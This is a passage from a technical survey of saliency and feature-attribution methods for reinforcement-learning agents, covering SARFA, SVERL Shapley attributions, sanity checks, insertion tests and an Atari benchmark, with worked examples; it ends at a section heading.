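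For the critic, Greydanus and colleagues used the same formula with the state-value in place of the logits:

$$S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s) - V(s')\big)^2.$$

This score measures how much a region affects the agent's estimate of its future reward. Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions most salient to the actor were generally very different from those most salient to the critic, even though the two shared every layer of the network except the last. In Space Invaders, for example, the actor's map highlighted a new target while the critic's map still highlighted an alien that the agent had just destroyed. When the agent shot at the new target, the critic's map highlighted it too, which the researchers interpreted as anticipation of the reward.

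Squaring exaggerates large changes. A region that shifts the state-value by 2 scores four times as high as one that shifts it by 1, so a squared map tends to show a few bright spots and little else.

### The value of the chosen action

The object score of Iyer and colleagues is narrower because it measures only the drop in the chosen move's action-value. A positive score still doesn't show that the object influenced the choice, because an action-value reflects both how promising the situation is and how much better the move is than the others.

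The first part can be much larger than the second. Huber and colleagues found that their Pac-Man agent had action-values of around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. Painting over a cluster of pellets might lower the value of every direction by 10, so the pellets would get a high score for whichever direction the agent chose. When Huber and colleagues tested saliency maps, they therefore separately measured the action-value, to represent the agent's estimate of the state, and the advantage, to represent its preference for the chosen action.

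### SARFA

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a score called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to isolate the features behind one action. They illustrated the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. The move works because a knight protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes White's position worse whatever move White plays, so a score based on the drop in the chosen action's value marks the queen as salient. A score based on the whole policy wrongly marks a black pawn on c6 as salient, because removing the pawn makes another bishop move, to b4, more attractive.

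SARFA deals with the queen by comparing action-values with one another. A softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1, and the method records how far the chosen action's share falls:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

The sum runs over every action $b$. If a perturbation lowers every action-value by the same amount, the shares don't change and $\Delta p$ is zero. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity.

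To deal with the pawn, SARFA looks at the other actions on their own. It applies a second softmax that leaves out $\hat a$, and measures how much the resulting distribution changes:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b \neq \hat a} e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a) \ln \frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}.$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero if they are identical and has no upper limit. SARFA converts it into a similarity between 0 and 1, then takes the harmonic mean of the similarity and the fall in the chosen action's share:

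$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

The score is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either of its components is low. A feature is supposed to score well only if removing it lowers the agent's preference for the chosen action in particular and leaves the ranking of the alternatives roughly unchanged. Puri and colleagues call this second condition relevance.

The shares only help compute the map for a DQN agent, but for an A2C or PPO agent, the investigator can replace the action-values with the logits, which makes the shares the policy's real action probabilities.

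### Three perturbations of one agent

Suppose an agent has three actions, left, stay and right, and chooses left. Their outputs, which could be logits or action-values, are 2, 1 and 0. Perturbation A lowers all three outputs by 1, perturbation B lowers only the output for left, and perturbation C swaps the outputs for stay and right.

| Perturbation | Outputs afterwards | Logit score | Drop in the chosen output | SARFA |
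|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| C | 2, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The logit score ranks A first, C second and B last. SARFA identifies only B as salient, and the drop in the chosen output does not distinguish A from B.

The logit score for perturbation A is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, the highest in the column. If the outputs are logits, this is an artefact, because A shifts them all equally, which has no effect on the policy. Subtracting the average logit before the comparison would fix this, and would give A, B and C scores of 0, 0.33 and 1. If the outputs are action-values, the change is real, because the agent now predicts one unit less reward whichever move it makes. The drop in the chosen output is 1 for the same reason. SARFA ignores this change by design.

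Perturbation B makes left no more attractive than staying. The softmax share of left falls from 0.67 to 0.42, so $\Delta p$ is 0.24. The outputs for stay and right have not changed, so $D_{KL}$ is 0 and $K$ is 1, which gives

$$S = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.243}{1 + 0.243} = 0.39.$$

The only perturbation that weakened the agent's preference for its chosen move changed just one logit, so its logit score is ½, the lowest of the three.

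Perturbation C does not change the output or the share of the action "left", so both action-specific scores are zero. An agent that samples its moves would still behave differently, because it would stay 9% of the time instead of 24% and go right 24% of the time instead of 9%. A score of zero is correct for explaining why the agent went left on this frame, but wrong for predicting its play over many frames.

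Suppose a fourth perturbation raises the output for stay from 1 to 3 and leaves the others unchanged. The drop score is zero because the output for left has not changed, so it fails to detect that a DQN agent would now stay instead of going left. SARFA gives this perturbation a score of 0.55, because left's share falls from 0.67 to 0.26.

The score of 0.55 is also a problem for SARFA. The output for left did not change, and Puri and colleagues included the relevance term to give low scores to features that affect only the alternatives. Here $D_{KL}$ is 0.17 and $K$ is 0.85, which barely reduces the result, and the feature scores higher than B. This happens because $S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, so when $\Delta p$ is small, $S$ is close to $2\Delta p$ for almost any value of $K$. To halve the score of perturbation B, $D_{KL}$ would have to exceed 5, which would require a drastic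 reordering of the alternatives.

Whether such a feature should score low is debatable. In the chess position, the pawn on c6 adds nothing to the bishop's move to b6. But the program would rate the move to b4 more highly if the pawn were gone, so the pawn is arguably part of the reason it preferred b6 to b4. The features that explain why an agent chose an action can differ from those that explain why it chose that action over a particular alternative. An investigator interested in one alternative could measure how much perturbing a feature changes the difference between the outputs for the two actions.

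The SARFA formula also needs a rule for perturbations that make the chosen action more likely. These make $\Delta p$ negative, which makes the score negative too unless $K$ is smaller than the rise in the action's share. If $K$ equals the rise, the formula divides by zero. Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1, so a program has to handle these cases separately, for instance by setting the score to zero. The score also depends on the scale of the action-values, which matters when comparing agents whose action-values have different scales.

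### How well SARFA did in chess

Puri and colleagues tested the score mainly on Stockfish 10, a chess program that evaluates positions with hand-written rules and searches ahead through possible moves. Stockfish is not fully differentiable, so gradient methods do not apply. They perturbed each position by removing one piece at a time, never a king, and compared only the moves that were legal both before and after the removal.

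Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles with a single correct move and asked three experts, all rated above 2200, to mark the pieces that mattered for it. SARFA's scores matched the majority opinion with an AUC of 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen important piece scored higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one 92% of the time. SARFA did better than the methods of Greydanus and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues. Its harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and $K$ also did better than either quantity alone, and better than their average, geometric mean or minimum. When Puri and colleagues removed a random piece that the experts considered unimportant and recomputed the maps, the AUC was still 0.92.

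Forty club-level players rated between 1600 and 2000 received 15 puzzles, each with either no saliency map or a map from one of the three methods.

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

Players with SARFA maps solved more puzzles than players with no map, and maps from both older scores seem to have misled people. Puri and colleagues gave no margins of error. If they divided the puzzles evenly, each percentage comes from about 150 answers and has a standard error of around 4 points, so the 16-point gap between SARFA and no map is probably not due to chance. The results for Iyer's score are harder to interpret because Puri and colleagues describe those maps as marginally better than no map, while their table shows them to be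 far worse.

Both experiments compare the maps with how humans play chess. Huber and colleagues object that agreement with experts does not show that a map reflects the agent's own reasoning. Stockfish could find the right move through a line of play that no expert had in mind, and an accurate map of that line would then score lower. The results support SARFA as a way of pointing people to the relevant pieces, but finding out whether it identifies what drives the agent requires tests on the agent itself.

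SARFA also has the same limits as other methods that remove one thing at a time. It can't show that an empty square matters, though an open file is often the reason for a chess move. Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces as well as removing them.

### Behaviour, predictions and return

All of these scores measure how an output changes on a single altered input, not whether the agent would do worse without the feature. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek addressed this gap with SVERL, first in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* and then more fully in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. SVERL applies the Shapley formula to three quantities. Let $C$ be the set of visible features, and $s_C$ their values in state $s$.

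For behaviour, the quantity is the conditional average of the policy's action probabilities described earlier:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

For predictions, an estimate of the state-value takes the place of the action probability:

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

The estimate $\hat V$ can be the agent's own critic or an outside observer's forecast, so this attribution is possible even if the agent has no critic.

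For outcomes, the quantity is the return the agent really achieves from $s$ when it has to act on the visible features alone:

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[G \mid S = s\big].$$

Here $G$ is the return and $\mu$ is a modified policy. It uses the averaged probabilities from the behaviour formula in $s$ and follows the original policy, with all features visible, in every other state. Any loss of reward must then come from what the agent did in $s$.

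Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that follows road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. At the first junction the arrow points right and the distance is 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second the arrow points left and the distance is 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. Each action costs 1 and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to an equally short route. Turning right at the second would have taken the car off the map, for a return of −1.

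| Junction | Quantity | Nothing visible | Arrow, distance or both visible | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| First | Return achieved | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Second | Return achieved | 4 | 9 | 2.5 |

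With nothing visible, the car is equally likely to be at either junction, so it turns right half the time and its predicted return is the average of 8 and 9. Either part of the sign is enough to identify the junction, so the Shapley formula splits the credit equally between the two parts.

At the first junction, the arrow and the distance both influence which way the car turns. They also lower the predicted return, because they show that the car is still far from its destination. They contribute nothing to the return the car achieves, because both turns are equally good. At the second junction, a car with no information goes off the map half the time, so its average return is (9 − 1)/2 = 4. The sign adds 5 units of reward there, 2.5 from each part.

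The equal split depends on how SVERL fills in hidden features. It uses conditional averages, so the distance gets credit for identifying the junction even if the car's network uses only the arrow. Beechey and colleagues also work out the case of a car that follows the arrow when it is visible and otherwise turns at random. For the right turn at the first junction, the arrow then gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0.

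### When the three attributions disagree

A saliency map of the state-value can be blank even when the agent is one mistake from losing. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the correct state-value is zero in every position. Beechey and colleagues examined a position where the agent must block the opponent's two marks in a line. The prediction attributions are zero for all nine squares, because no square helps to predict a result that never varies. The outcome attributions are highest for the opponent's two marks, because an agent without access to those marks would often fail to block.

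A value map can also make a feature look important when the agent does not need it to choose an action. In a small grid where the best move is always north, the agent could ignore its coordinates and perform just as well. But squares nearer the goal have higher values (9 instead of 8), so the vertical coordinate gets a prediction score of −0.5 in the lower squares. An investigator who relied on the value map would wrongly conclude that the agent's behaviour depends on its position. Several earlier studies applied SHAP to a state-value function. According to the framework, their results describe a forecast and should not be read as explanations of behaviour.

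A feature's contribution to behaviour can differ from its contribution to outcome even when the action affects reward. In another small grid, Beechey and colleagues found a square where the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move, but the two contributed equally to the return. This was because the horizontal coordinate also raised the probability of the worst move, which cancelled its advantage. A score that tracks only one action, as SARFA's does, would not show this effect.

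A feature can also have a negative outcome score. In a grid where the best move is east from one square and north from all the others, knowing only the vertical coordinate, even though it was accurate, made the agent more likely to go east from a square where it should have gone north.

In a simplified version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, explaining prediction gives a different result from explaining behaviour or outcome. The secret code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent guesses AA first. It learns that one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA as possibilities. This clue gets a positive score for behaviour and outcome because the agent uses it to choose its next guess. Its prediction score is negative because most other clues would have identified the code outright, so receiving this one lowers the expected return.

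A person can check the answers in these small examples by reasoning. However, the examples come from the method's inventors, who chose some of them for having a constant policy or a constant value. The 2023 experiments included a randomly constructed grid of 80 states with neither property, and the prediction and outcome scores still differed persistently. The difference is therefore not limited to those special cases, though this result does not show how large it is for an agent that plays from images.

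It is easy to explain an incorrect result convincingly. In the original SVERL experiments on Taxi, a game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, the vertical coordinate appeared to matter more to performance than the horizontal one. Beechey and colleagues explained this by the penalty for trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place, but later reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. They say they made the mistaken explanation because they considered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over, and they recommend testing any such explanation separately.

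### What an outcome score costs

Behaviour and prediction scores need the agent's outputs and a record of the states it visits. An outcome score also needs the environment, or a good simulator of it, because the investigator has to keep running the modified policy and add up the reward. An outcome score is still model-agnostic, since it doesn't require access to the network's internals, but someone who has only a log of past observations and outputs cannot compute it.

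Computation grows quickly with the number of features. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4 by 4 game of Minesweeper as close to the limit for exact calculation. It has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which makes roughly 11 billion combinations of a state and a set of visible features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* replaces most of this work with trained networks. One network receives observations in which an impossible value marks each hidden feature, and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. States that share the visible features give it the same input, so training with a squared error pushes its output towards the average of the policy's probabilities across those states, which is the quantity the behaviour formula requires. Another network learns to output the Shapley values of all the features. After training, an explanation takes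 a single run of this network plus a small correction that makes the scores add up to the correct total. To explain outcomes, a learned value function receives the state being explained and the set of visible features as extra inputs.

The learned values are exact only if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible weights. In practice, the saliency map reflects the errors of two more models as well as the agent's behaviour. Those models also need further training whenever the policy changes, so comparing ten trained agents requires fitting ten sets of models.

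Hiding a feature in one state at a time can understate its importance. For example, a driver who misses one lane marking will see the next one a moment later. The original SVERL therefore has a global version in which the agent cannot see the feature in any state, and the investigator averages the scores over the states the agent normally visits. In the grid where the best moves are east and north, the horizontal coordinate had a global score of 1.43 and the vertical one 0.64.

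An investigator comparing agents may want a saliency profile, which is the saliency of each feature averaged over many observations. SVERL's outcome scores can be averaged this way, but its behaviour and prediction scores cannot. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average behaviour score of any feature, weighted by how often the agent visits each state, is always zero, and so is the average prediction score. In the road-sign example, the arrow's behaviour scores for turning right are 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, and its prediction scores are −0.25 and 0.25. These scores cancel because each is a deviation from the agent's own average. The outcome scores of 0 and 2.5 average to 1.25 because their baseline is not an average over states. For behaviour and predictions, an investigator can instead average the absolute values, which loses the sign, or average over a selected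 group of states, such as those just before a collision.

### Continuous actions

A robot's policy usually outputs continuous quantities, such as torques. In many such policies, the network outputs a mean $\mu(s)$, and the agent draws its action from a Gaussian with that mean and a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of any exact torque is zero, so SVERL's behaviour score for discrete actions does not apply. SARFA does not apply directly either, because it compares the chosen action with a finite list of alternatives.

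The usual replacement is to explain the mean. With one feature hidden at a time, the score is $\mu(s) - \mu(s')$. If hiding a pendulum's angular velocity lowers the mean torque from 0.8 to 0.3, the velocity scores 0.5, and the sign shows which way it pushed the action. The SVERL framework uses

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

and divides the difference between $\mu(s)$ and the agent's average action among the features with the Shapley formula. An average of this kind makes no sense for discrete moves, because there is no action halfway between left and right.

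An investigator who wants to measure the change in the policy as a distribution, as the logit score tries to do for discrete actions, can use the KL divergence between the two bell curves. For equal widths it is

$$\frac{\big(\mu(s) - \mu(s')\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The change of 0.5 in the pendulum's torque gives 12.5 if $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 0.125 if $\sigma$ is 1, so the same shift counts for more when the policy is less noisy. If the agent runs without noise after training, the raw change in the mean better describes what it will do.

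A policy that controls a robot with several joints outputs a mean action for each joint. Making a separate map for each mean keeps the results interpretable but produces more maps. Combining the changes in all the means into one distance is more compact, but the investigator must first rescale the actions. Otherwise, a hip motor with a range of 100 units would outweigh an ankle motor with a range of 10.

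Explaining only the mean action misses features that affect how much a policy's actions vary. Some policies output both the mean and the spread of their action distribution. Hiding a distance sensor from such a policy might make its actions more erratic without changing the mean, in which case the sensor would score zero.

Averages of continuous actions can also produce behaviour that the policy never shows. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle and one sensor indicates which side is clear. The policy steers to −1 if the left is clear and to +1 if the right is clear, and each happens half the time. With the sensor hidden, the average steering is 0, so the car drives straight into the obstacle. If getting past is worth 10 and a crash is worth 0, the sensor gets an outcome score of 10. A policy with discrete moves would average the probabilities instead, choose left or right at random, and get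 past half the time, so the same sensor would score 5. The framework suggests using the averaged mean for continuous outcome scores but leaves the details to later work. Adapting its sampling method for discrete actions could avoid the problem. In that method, the agent picks a past state that matches the visible features and acts as it would have there.

There is less evidence on how these scores behave in practice than there is for discrete actions. The SVERL framework has no worked example with continuous actions, because that would require estimating how often the agent visits each part of a continuous space. Several researchers had earlier applied SHAP to policies that output an action directly, on tasks such as planning a drone's path, automatic docking and moving a lever with a robot. Beechey and colleagues treat such policies as the special case in which the bell curve has zero width.

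## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the policy

Chess experts' agreement with a SARFA map shows that the map is plausible, meaning that it makes sense to people. Their agreement doesn't show fidelity, which is how closely the map matches what drives the agent's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of saliency methods, treats plausibility and fidelity as separate quantities because a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

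A saliency map can look sensible without reflecting the policy. For example, a program that traces the edges in a Breakout frame would outline the ball, the paddle and the bricks, which would look like a sensible saliency map. But the outline would be the same for a strong agent, an untrained one, and one that ignores the ball. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) credits this warning about edge detectors to Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

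Fidelity is hard to measure because nobody knows what the correct map is. For image classifiers, researchers can get around this by adding an artificial feature that the network must use to classify the images perfectly, then checking whether the map highlights it. Huber and colleagues doubt that this would work for game-playing agents, because there is no ready-made dataset to edit and it is unclear how an agent's long-term decisions should respond to an artificial feature. They instead used two indirect tests, a sanity check that damages only the network and an insertion test that changes only the frame.

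### Randomising the network

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so randomizing them should change a map that reflects the network. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$. If randomizing changes the trained weights from 3 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 1, $x_2$ now ranks above $x_1$ in the map. An edge detector would produce the same output both times because it doesn't use the weights.

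For a DQN agent, the check goes as follows:

1. Make a saliency map of one frame with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make a new map of the same frame.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while keeping the others intact. In a separate test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two gradient-based methods for image classifiers, are largely insensitive to both the weights and the labels, even though they do well on other metrics.

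Huber and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer version on 1,000 states from each of four games. They compared maps with three similarity measures: Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels; structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness; and a correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which compares the edges. To check that a high value meant similar maps, they first applied the measures to 100 pairs of random maps, and all the averages were below 0.04. They also measured similarity with each new map multiplied by −1 and kept the higher of the two values, so a map that had only changed sign did not count as different.

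Most of the perturbation methods depended on the network's weights about as much as the best gradient methods did in earlier tests. LIME had a very high HOG similarity but did well on the other two measures. Huber and colleagues attribute the high similarity to LIME's superpixels, which have the same hard borders whatever the weights are. It is therefore probably an artefact of the measure.

More seriously, the maps from the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer most directly affects the agent's decision. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find the cause. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but scoring only the action-value of the chosen action, instead of the squared change in all the outputs, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

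Their explanation is that the original score measures a general disturbance across all the outputs. A short calculation supports it. Let $h$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, $h'$ the same activations after the blur, and $W$ the output weights for $m$ actions. The blur score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W(h-h')\rVert^2$. If the weights in $W$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the average score over all possible draws is

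$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, m\, \tau^2\, \lVert h-h' \rVert^2 .$$

On average, a random output layer gives a map of how strongly each blur disturbs the hidden layer. The original map is likely to resemble this one, because a blur that barely disturbs the hidden layer can't change the outputs much. The chosen action's score is the difference $w \cdot (h-h')$, where $w$ is that action's row of weights. With random weights, this difference can be positive or negative, which changes the order in which the regions rank.

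The same reasoning applies to the version of the blur method that Beylier and colleagues used. It scores the change in the last hidden layer, so the output weights don't affect the score, and the first step of a sanity check would leave their blur maps unchanged. These maps can show what information reaches the last hidden layer, but not which parts of it the agent uses to choose an action.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that a method works, since a method that drew fresh random noise every time would also pass. Huber and colleagues use it only to find methods that don't work at all. Failing the check isn't always conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) found in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the images. They made images containing two objects and trained one network to classify by the first object and another to classify by the second.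 On these tasks both ordinary and guided backpropagation passed a modified check, so the check gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

Atari frames could cause a similar problem. Painting black over a black background changes nothing, so an occlusion map gives the empty parts of the screen the same score for every network, trained or random. Some of the similarity between two networks' maps then comes from the frame.

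The sanity check also requires access to the weights, so it isn't model-agnostic even when the saliency method is. An investigator who can only query an agent through a remote interface has to check the method on another agent and hope that the result carries over. The insertion test doesn't require access to the weights.

### Uncovering the frame pixel by pixel

The insertion test starts with a frame in which every pixel is hidden. The investigator uncovers the pixels in order of saliency, highest first, and runs the agent after each step. If the most salient pixels are the ones that matter, the output for the chosen action should recover quickly. The map's score is the area under the curve of this output plotted at each step.

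Suppose an agent's action-value for moving left is 5 if the ball is visible and 0 otherwise. Dividing by 5 makes the curve end at 1. If the map ranks the ball first, the curve rises to 1 almost immediately, so the area under it is close to 1. If the map ranks the ball in the middle, the area is about ½.

Huber and colleagues uncovered each 84 by 84 frame in 84 steps of 84 pixels, or about 1.2% of the frame per step. For LIME, they uncovered the superpixels in order of saliency and the pixels within each superpixel in random order. They left out the reverse test, which deletes the most salient pixels first, because they thought it too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps.

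The investigator also has to decide how to hide the pixels. Huber and colleagues ran the test once with the pixels set to black, which deletes most objects from an Atari screen, and once with them set to random values between 0 and 1.

They ran the test separately for the action-value of the chosen action and for an estimate of its advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b} Q(s,b),$$

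where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With action-values of 5, 3 and 1, the best action has an estimated advantage of 2. The formula subtracts a plain average over the actions rather than the value of following the policy. For a DQN agent that always takes the action with the highest value, the true advantage of the chosen action would be zero in every state, which would leave nothing to measure.

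Some states have much higher action-values than others, so Huber and colleagues also tried several ways of rescaling the curves and kept the ones that gave the smallest spread across states. They divided each action-value curve by the output on the original frame and left the advantage curves unscaled. Rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 gave by far the largest spread, with standard deviations of up to 165 for the advantage. They think this happened because the agents sometimes valued a fully hidden screen more highly than the real one, which turned the curve upside down.

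### The Atari benchmark

Huber and colleagues trained one DQN agent for each of four games. DQN plays Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Ms. Pac-Man (Pac-Man in their tables) and Frostbite badly. They tested occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME against a baseline of random maps. They ran LIME with three segmentation programs.

Before the main test, they tried 4,918 combinations of settings, such as patch sizes and numbers of masks. Running each one on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so they used ten varied states instead. They chose ten on which the ranking of 28 occlusion settings was close to the ranking on the 1,000 Pac-Man states, with rank correlations of 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the action-value. They scored the settings with the insertion test itself and kept the best one that took no more than three seconds per map.

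Occlusion with a single-pixel patch had a combined tuning score of 6.76, but it took 11 seconds per map, which exceeded the time limit. The two-pixel patch that met the limit scored 2.33. The benchmark therefore compares the methods at similar computation times rather than at their best settings.

The table gives the results when pixels were hidden with black. Each cell shows the mean area plus or minus the standard deviation over 1,000 states. "LIME" is the version that uses the SLIC segmentation program.

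| Game and output | Occlusion | SARFA | LIME | RISE | Blur | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, action-value | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 0.83 ± 1.8 | 2.47 ± 4.4 | 1.01 ± 1.8 | 0.66 ± 0.8 | 0.53 ± 0.8 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 ± 1.6 | 1.70 ± 0.8 | 0.67 ± 0.5 | 0.21 ± 0.4 | 0.15 ± 0.3 | 0.06 ± 0.3 |
| Breakout, action-value | 3.16 ± 4.2 | 1.97 ± 2.0 | 6.12 ± 9.7 | 3.39 ± 4.2 | 3.04 ± 4.2 | 2.13 ± 3.1 |
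| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 ± 0.5 | 0.53 ± 1.1 | 0.71 ± 1.4 | 0.29 ± 0.6 | 0.19 ± 0.6 | 0.07 ± 0.2 |
| Frostbite, action-value | 5.65 ± 3.1 | 1.53 ± 1.6 | 3.25 ± 2.5 | 2.40 ± 1.7 | 0.58 ± 0.2 | 0.51 ± 0.4 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 ± 0.9 | 1.22 ± 0.9 | 0.26 ± 0.3 | 0.25 ± 0.3 | 0.20 ± 0.2 | 0.16 ± 0.2 |
| Space Invaders, action-value | 1.01 ± 0.2 | 0.74 ± 0.2 | 1.11 ± 0.3 | 0.89 ± 0.1 | 0.73 ± 0.1 | 0.56 ± 0.1 |
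| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 ± 0.4 | 0.59 ± 0.4 | 0.29 ± 0.2 | 0.21 ± 0.2 | 0.26 ± 0.3 | 0.13 ± 0.2 |

SARFA scored highest for the advantage in every game except Breakout, as expected from its design. Occlusion had the highest action-value scores in Pac-Man and Frostbite, but LIME was close behind, with Felzenszwalb segmentation in Pac-Man (2.83 ± 5.3) and with Quickshift in Frostbite (5.12 ± 4.1). Occlusion came close to LIME in Space Invaders. In Breakout, LIME scored highest for both the advantage and the action value, and its best action-value score, 7.48 ± 9.6, came with Felzenszwalb segmentation. Occlusion did no better than a random map for the advantage in Breakout.

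The maps also suggest that SARFA and occlusion capture different things. None of the SARFA maps for Pac-Man that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the score display as relevant, whereas maps from the other methods often did. The score helps predict future reward, but the agent doesn't need it to choose a direction.

Some of the areas are surprisingly large. The action-value curves end at 1, so an area of 5.65 means that the Frostbite agent predicted, on average, more than five times as much reward from partly hidden frames as from complete ones. These predictions may be reasonable. Occlusion gives negative scores to objects that lower the action-value, such as enemies, so the test uncovers them last, and a screen without enemies should have a higher value. Or the agent may be reacting arbitrarily to frames that could never occur in the game. The area alone doesn't show which explanation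 is right. The blur method squares its scores, which removes their sign, so it tends to reveal enemies early and is at a disadvantage when the test measures the action-value.

Hiding the pixels with random values instead changed the results completely. Huber and colleagues had found while tuning the settings that this depended on the colour used to make the maps, so they added grey occlusion and a blurred version of SARFA.

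| Game and output | Occlusion, black | Occlusion, grey | SARFA, black | SARFA, blurred | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, action-value | 0.54 ± 1.3 | 2.98 ± 3.5 | 0.76 ± 1.2 | 1.00 ± 2.2 | 1.10 ± 2.0 | 0.85 ± 1.5 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | −0.52 ± 1.2 | 0.44 ± 1.8 | −0.74 ± 1.3 | 1.12 ± 1.0 | −0.01 ± 1.1 | −0.22 ± 1.0 |
| Breakout, action-value | −0.72 ± 2.5 | −0.83 ± 2.6 | −3.19 ± 3.9 | −0.80 ± 3.4 | −0.97 ± 2.7 | −2.21 ± 2.9 |
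| Breakout, advantage | −0.42 ± 4.7 | 0.40 ± 5.3 | −0.92 ± 8.4 | −0.40 ± 5.8 | 0.85 ± 6.1 | −0.76 ± 5.8 |
| Frostbite, action-value | 0.56 ± 1.0 | 3.54 ± 2.3 | 0.73 ± 1.0 | 1.13 ± 1.2 | 0.92 ± 1.1 | 0.88 ± 1.1 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.31 ± 1.1 | 0.66 ± 1.1 | 0.20 ± 1.2 | 0.73 ± 1.2 | 0.35 ± 0.9 | 0.40 ± 1.2 |
| Space Invaders, action-value | −0.70 ± 0.6 | 0.07 ± 0.7 | −0.80 ± 0.6 | −0.75 ± 0.7 | −0.39 ± 0.4 | −1.10 ± 0.8 |
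| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.76 ± 3.5 | 1.04 ± 3.5 | 0.79 ± 3.7 | 1.02 ± 3.7 | 0.66 ± 2.8 | 0.89 ± 4.2 |

For the advantage, random maps scored higher than all of the original methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders, but the margins are tiny. In Frostbite, random maps scored 0.40 and the blur method scored 0.38. Each score is a mean over 1,000 states, with a standard error of about 0.04 if the states are independent. In Pac-Man, SARFA with black circles scored −0.74 and random maps scored −0.22, a gap too large to dismiss as sampling error.

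Grey occlusion and blurred SARFA did much better, but only when random values hid the pixels. When black hid them, grey occlusion in Pac-Man fell to 0.32 ± 0.2, below the 0.53 of a random map. One likely reason is that random values between 0 and 1 average out to mid-grey. Blurring was supposed to avoid depending on a colour, but it also worked well only with random values. RISE was the least sensitive to the choice of replacement values, but its results were mediocre, particularly for the advantage.

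Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods identifies the most relevant region in general. SARFA with black circles, for example, shows which objects' presence affected the choice of action, because black deletes objects from these games. They advise researchers to decide first what they want the maps to show and then tune the method to fit, rather than adjusting the settings until the maps look reasonable.

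The journal version of the benchmark reports the same main results as the preprint but discusses limitations at greater length. The formula for SARFA also differs. The preprint of Huber and colleagues gives $K$ as the KL divergence, which would give a higher score to a feature for disturbing the other actions. The journal version gives $K$ as $1/(1+D_{KL})$, as Puri and colleagues defined it.

### When the metrics disagree

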